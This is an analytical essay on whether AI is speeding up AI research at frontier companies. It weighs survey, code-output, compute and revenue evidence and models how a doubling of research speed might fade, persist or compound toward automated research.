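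Suppose a new design cuts the computing power needed for training by a factor of 1.1 in small runs and 4 in very large ones. A study that compares algorithms across a decade of growing scale could credit the design with the full factor of 4, although most of that saving came from the increase in scale. If a company measures progress every few months, its scale changes little between measurements, so growth in computing power inflates each measurement only slightly. Davidson is guessing how companies measure progress, and asks them to publish the data that would show whether the guess is right.

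### Surveys, code and computing budgets

Most other evidence measures how much AI companies use their own models and how helpful their staff find them. These numbers are easier to obtain than measurements of progress but harder to interpret.

In METR's 2026 survey, technical workers reported that AI gave them a median gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work and 3 times in speed. The gain in speed may be larger because people use AI for many quick tasks that they would otherwise have skipped. Asked about value in the same words for each date, respondents put the gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. They therefore expected growth in the gain to slow from 54% in the year to March 2026 to 25% in the following year, rather than compound.

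Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview, and the company said this was consistent with its own experience. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would be just as happy to have no AI if every technical employee could do four hours of work in each hour, including thinking, writing and meetings. The post calls this very unlikely, but says that strong evidence for it would make the author expect powerful AI far sooner.

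There are also specific reasons to distrust Anthropic's surveys. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier one, from the company's February 2026 risk report, and criticised its small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one.

Counts of code don't rely on self-reports. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic merged eight times as much code per contributor per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argues that if a line of code is worth as much as before, this implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's total output, though others at METR disagree.

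The assumption about code quality matters a great deal. If coding has a weight of 40% in research output under the Cobb–Douglas rule, eight times as much code raises output by a factor of 2.3. If half of the new code is padding, useful code increases only fourfold, and research output rises by a factor of 1.7.

The share of code that AI writes is even less informative. If total code output grows eightfold and AI writes 80% of it, people still write 1.6 times as much code as they did before. Much of the AI's code could then add to human work rather than replace it.

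OpenAI's figure, the 100-fold rise in the share of research computing that runs AI for internal coding, measures an input. It shows that the company thinks its agents are worth a great deal of computing power, but it doesn't show how much they discover. The share also can't keep rising at that rate for long, because it can't exceed 100%.

Revenue is another imperfect indicator of acceleration. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (spring 2026) found that frontier companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth sped up partly because Anthropic's share of the total was rising. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold. Their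 combined revenue grows by factors of 4.1, 4.9 and 6.4 in successive years, although neither company's growth rate changes.

### Three reasons for a doubling

Even if METR's central estimate is exactly right, the doubling at Anthropic may be the temporary effect of a one-time improvement in tools, the result of faster growth in research inputs, or the start of compounding.

The idea production function gives a rough picture of each. The table assumes that a new model generation arrives every half year, that the return to research is 1.5 (λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4), and that efficiency tripled every year before the speed-up. Each entry is the speed of progress relative to that earlier pace.

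| Cause of the doubling | Now | After one generation | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time gain from better tools | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Research inputs keep growing twice as fast as before | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

A one-time gain fades because faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner. The number of people and the amount of computing power keep growing at their old rates, which can sustain only the old pace.

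In the second row, the company keeps up the faster pace by adding inputs faster. If research inputs used to triple every year, they now have to grow ninefold a year. A company can manage that for a while by moving computing power from other uses to AI agents, but eventually there is no more to move. If input growth returned to normal after one generation, the speed would fall to 1.7 after the second generation and 1.5 after the third.

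Compounding differs because each generation raises the speed further. The third row shows complete automation for simplicity. Acceleration can begin before automation is complete, but the increases would then be smaller and harder to detect.

After one generation, all three results would fall within METR's current range of 1.3 to 3. After two, strong compounding would start to be distinguishable. Telling a fading gain from steady input growth might take three generations or more, and benchmark saturation could hide the difference.

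A slowdown would not prove that people were still doing the essential work. With β = 0.8, and therefore a return to research of 0.75, complete automation would give speeds of 1.6, 1.4 and 1.2 after the next three generations. These speeds are almost the same as those for a one-time gain. To tell the two cases apart, a company would have to know how much of the research its AI could do alone.

The past year provides a little evidence. If a single improvement had doubled the speed in October 2025 and nothing else had changed, the speed would have fallen to about 1.5 times its original level by October 2026. A steady doubling over the year therefore suggests that effective inputs kept growing, as they would if successive models became more useful to researchers. But the data can't rule out a fading gain, because METR's confidence interval extends down to 1.5 and the result depends on how one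 treats the jump at Mythos.

### From twice as fast to an explosion

Cotra argues that a twofold acceleration implies a much larger gain in researchers' productivity, because capabilities depend on training compute as well as algorithms. If algorithms used to provide 60% of progress and training compute 40%, algorithmic progress has to become 2.7 times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

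Finding better algorithms requires both labour and experiments. If the two have equal weight, the gain in labour must be the square of the gain in algorithmic progress, or fourfold to ninefold. Cotra then allows for the easy ideas that faster research has already used up, and arrives at roughly tenfold. Anthropic staff have informally reported a gain of about twelvefold from internal models.

The close match is weak confirmation, because staff reports have been unreliable before and the calculation is sensitive to the weight of labour. If labour has a weight of one third instead of one half, the required gain before the allowance is 8 to 27 times. If progress has sped up by only 1.4 times, as in the comparison across all developers, the required gain is far smaller.

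A twelvefold gain would also not settle whether the software loop has reached its threshold. The 15% calibration requires about that much gain over 16 index points, but the internal models are probably more than 16 points ahead. Spread over 25 points, the gain would be about 10% per point, close to the earlier estimate of 9%.

Cotra extrapolates from the tenfold gain but calls the extrapolation naive. If AI now lets researchers do about a year's work in a month, better AI should soon let them do it in less time, which would bring still better AI. If this continues to compound, superintelligence arrives within a year. Better models will probably help researchers more, but progress accelerates only if that extra help outweighs the growing difficulty of research, and the observed doubling doesn't show that it does. In the calculations above, the same starting speed led to 5.9 times the old pace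 with one value of β and 1.2 times with another.

Mowshowitz reaches a similar conclusion to Cotra's and notes that progress is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid automation. Mowshowitz also quotes Benjamin Todd, who uses Anthropic's data on its own research to project that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that automation will plausibly be almost complete by the end of that year.

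Such projections depend heavily on the shape of the curve. A straight line through the two published shares, 1% in March 2026 and 26% in August, reaches 50% in January 2027 and 100% in November. An S-shaped curve through the same points reaches 50% around October 2026 and 90% by January 2027. Both projections assume that the remaining tasks are no harder to automate than the first 26% were. Even at 100%, people would still supervise the work.

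In *Import AI 455*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) estimates at least a 60% chance of closure by the end of 2028, meaning that an AI system could build its own successor without human involvement. This would be a major change even if research slowed down afterwards.

Recent forecasts have often been too cautious. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, which introduced a pilot study of such predictions, suggested that AI agents might match human researchers on months-long projects "in under a decade". Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, which was far too low if METR's central estimate is correct. This pattern of caution is a good reason to take short timelines seriously, though it doesn't show that the next doubling will come as easily as the last.
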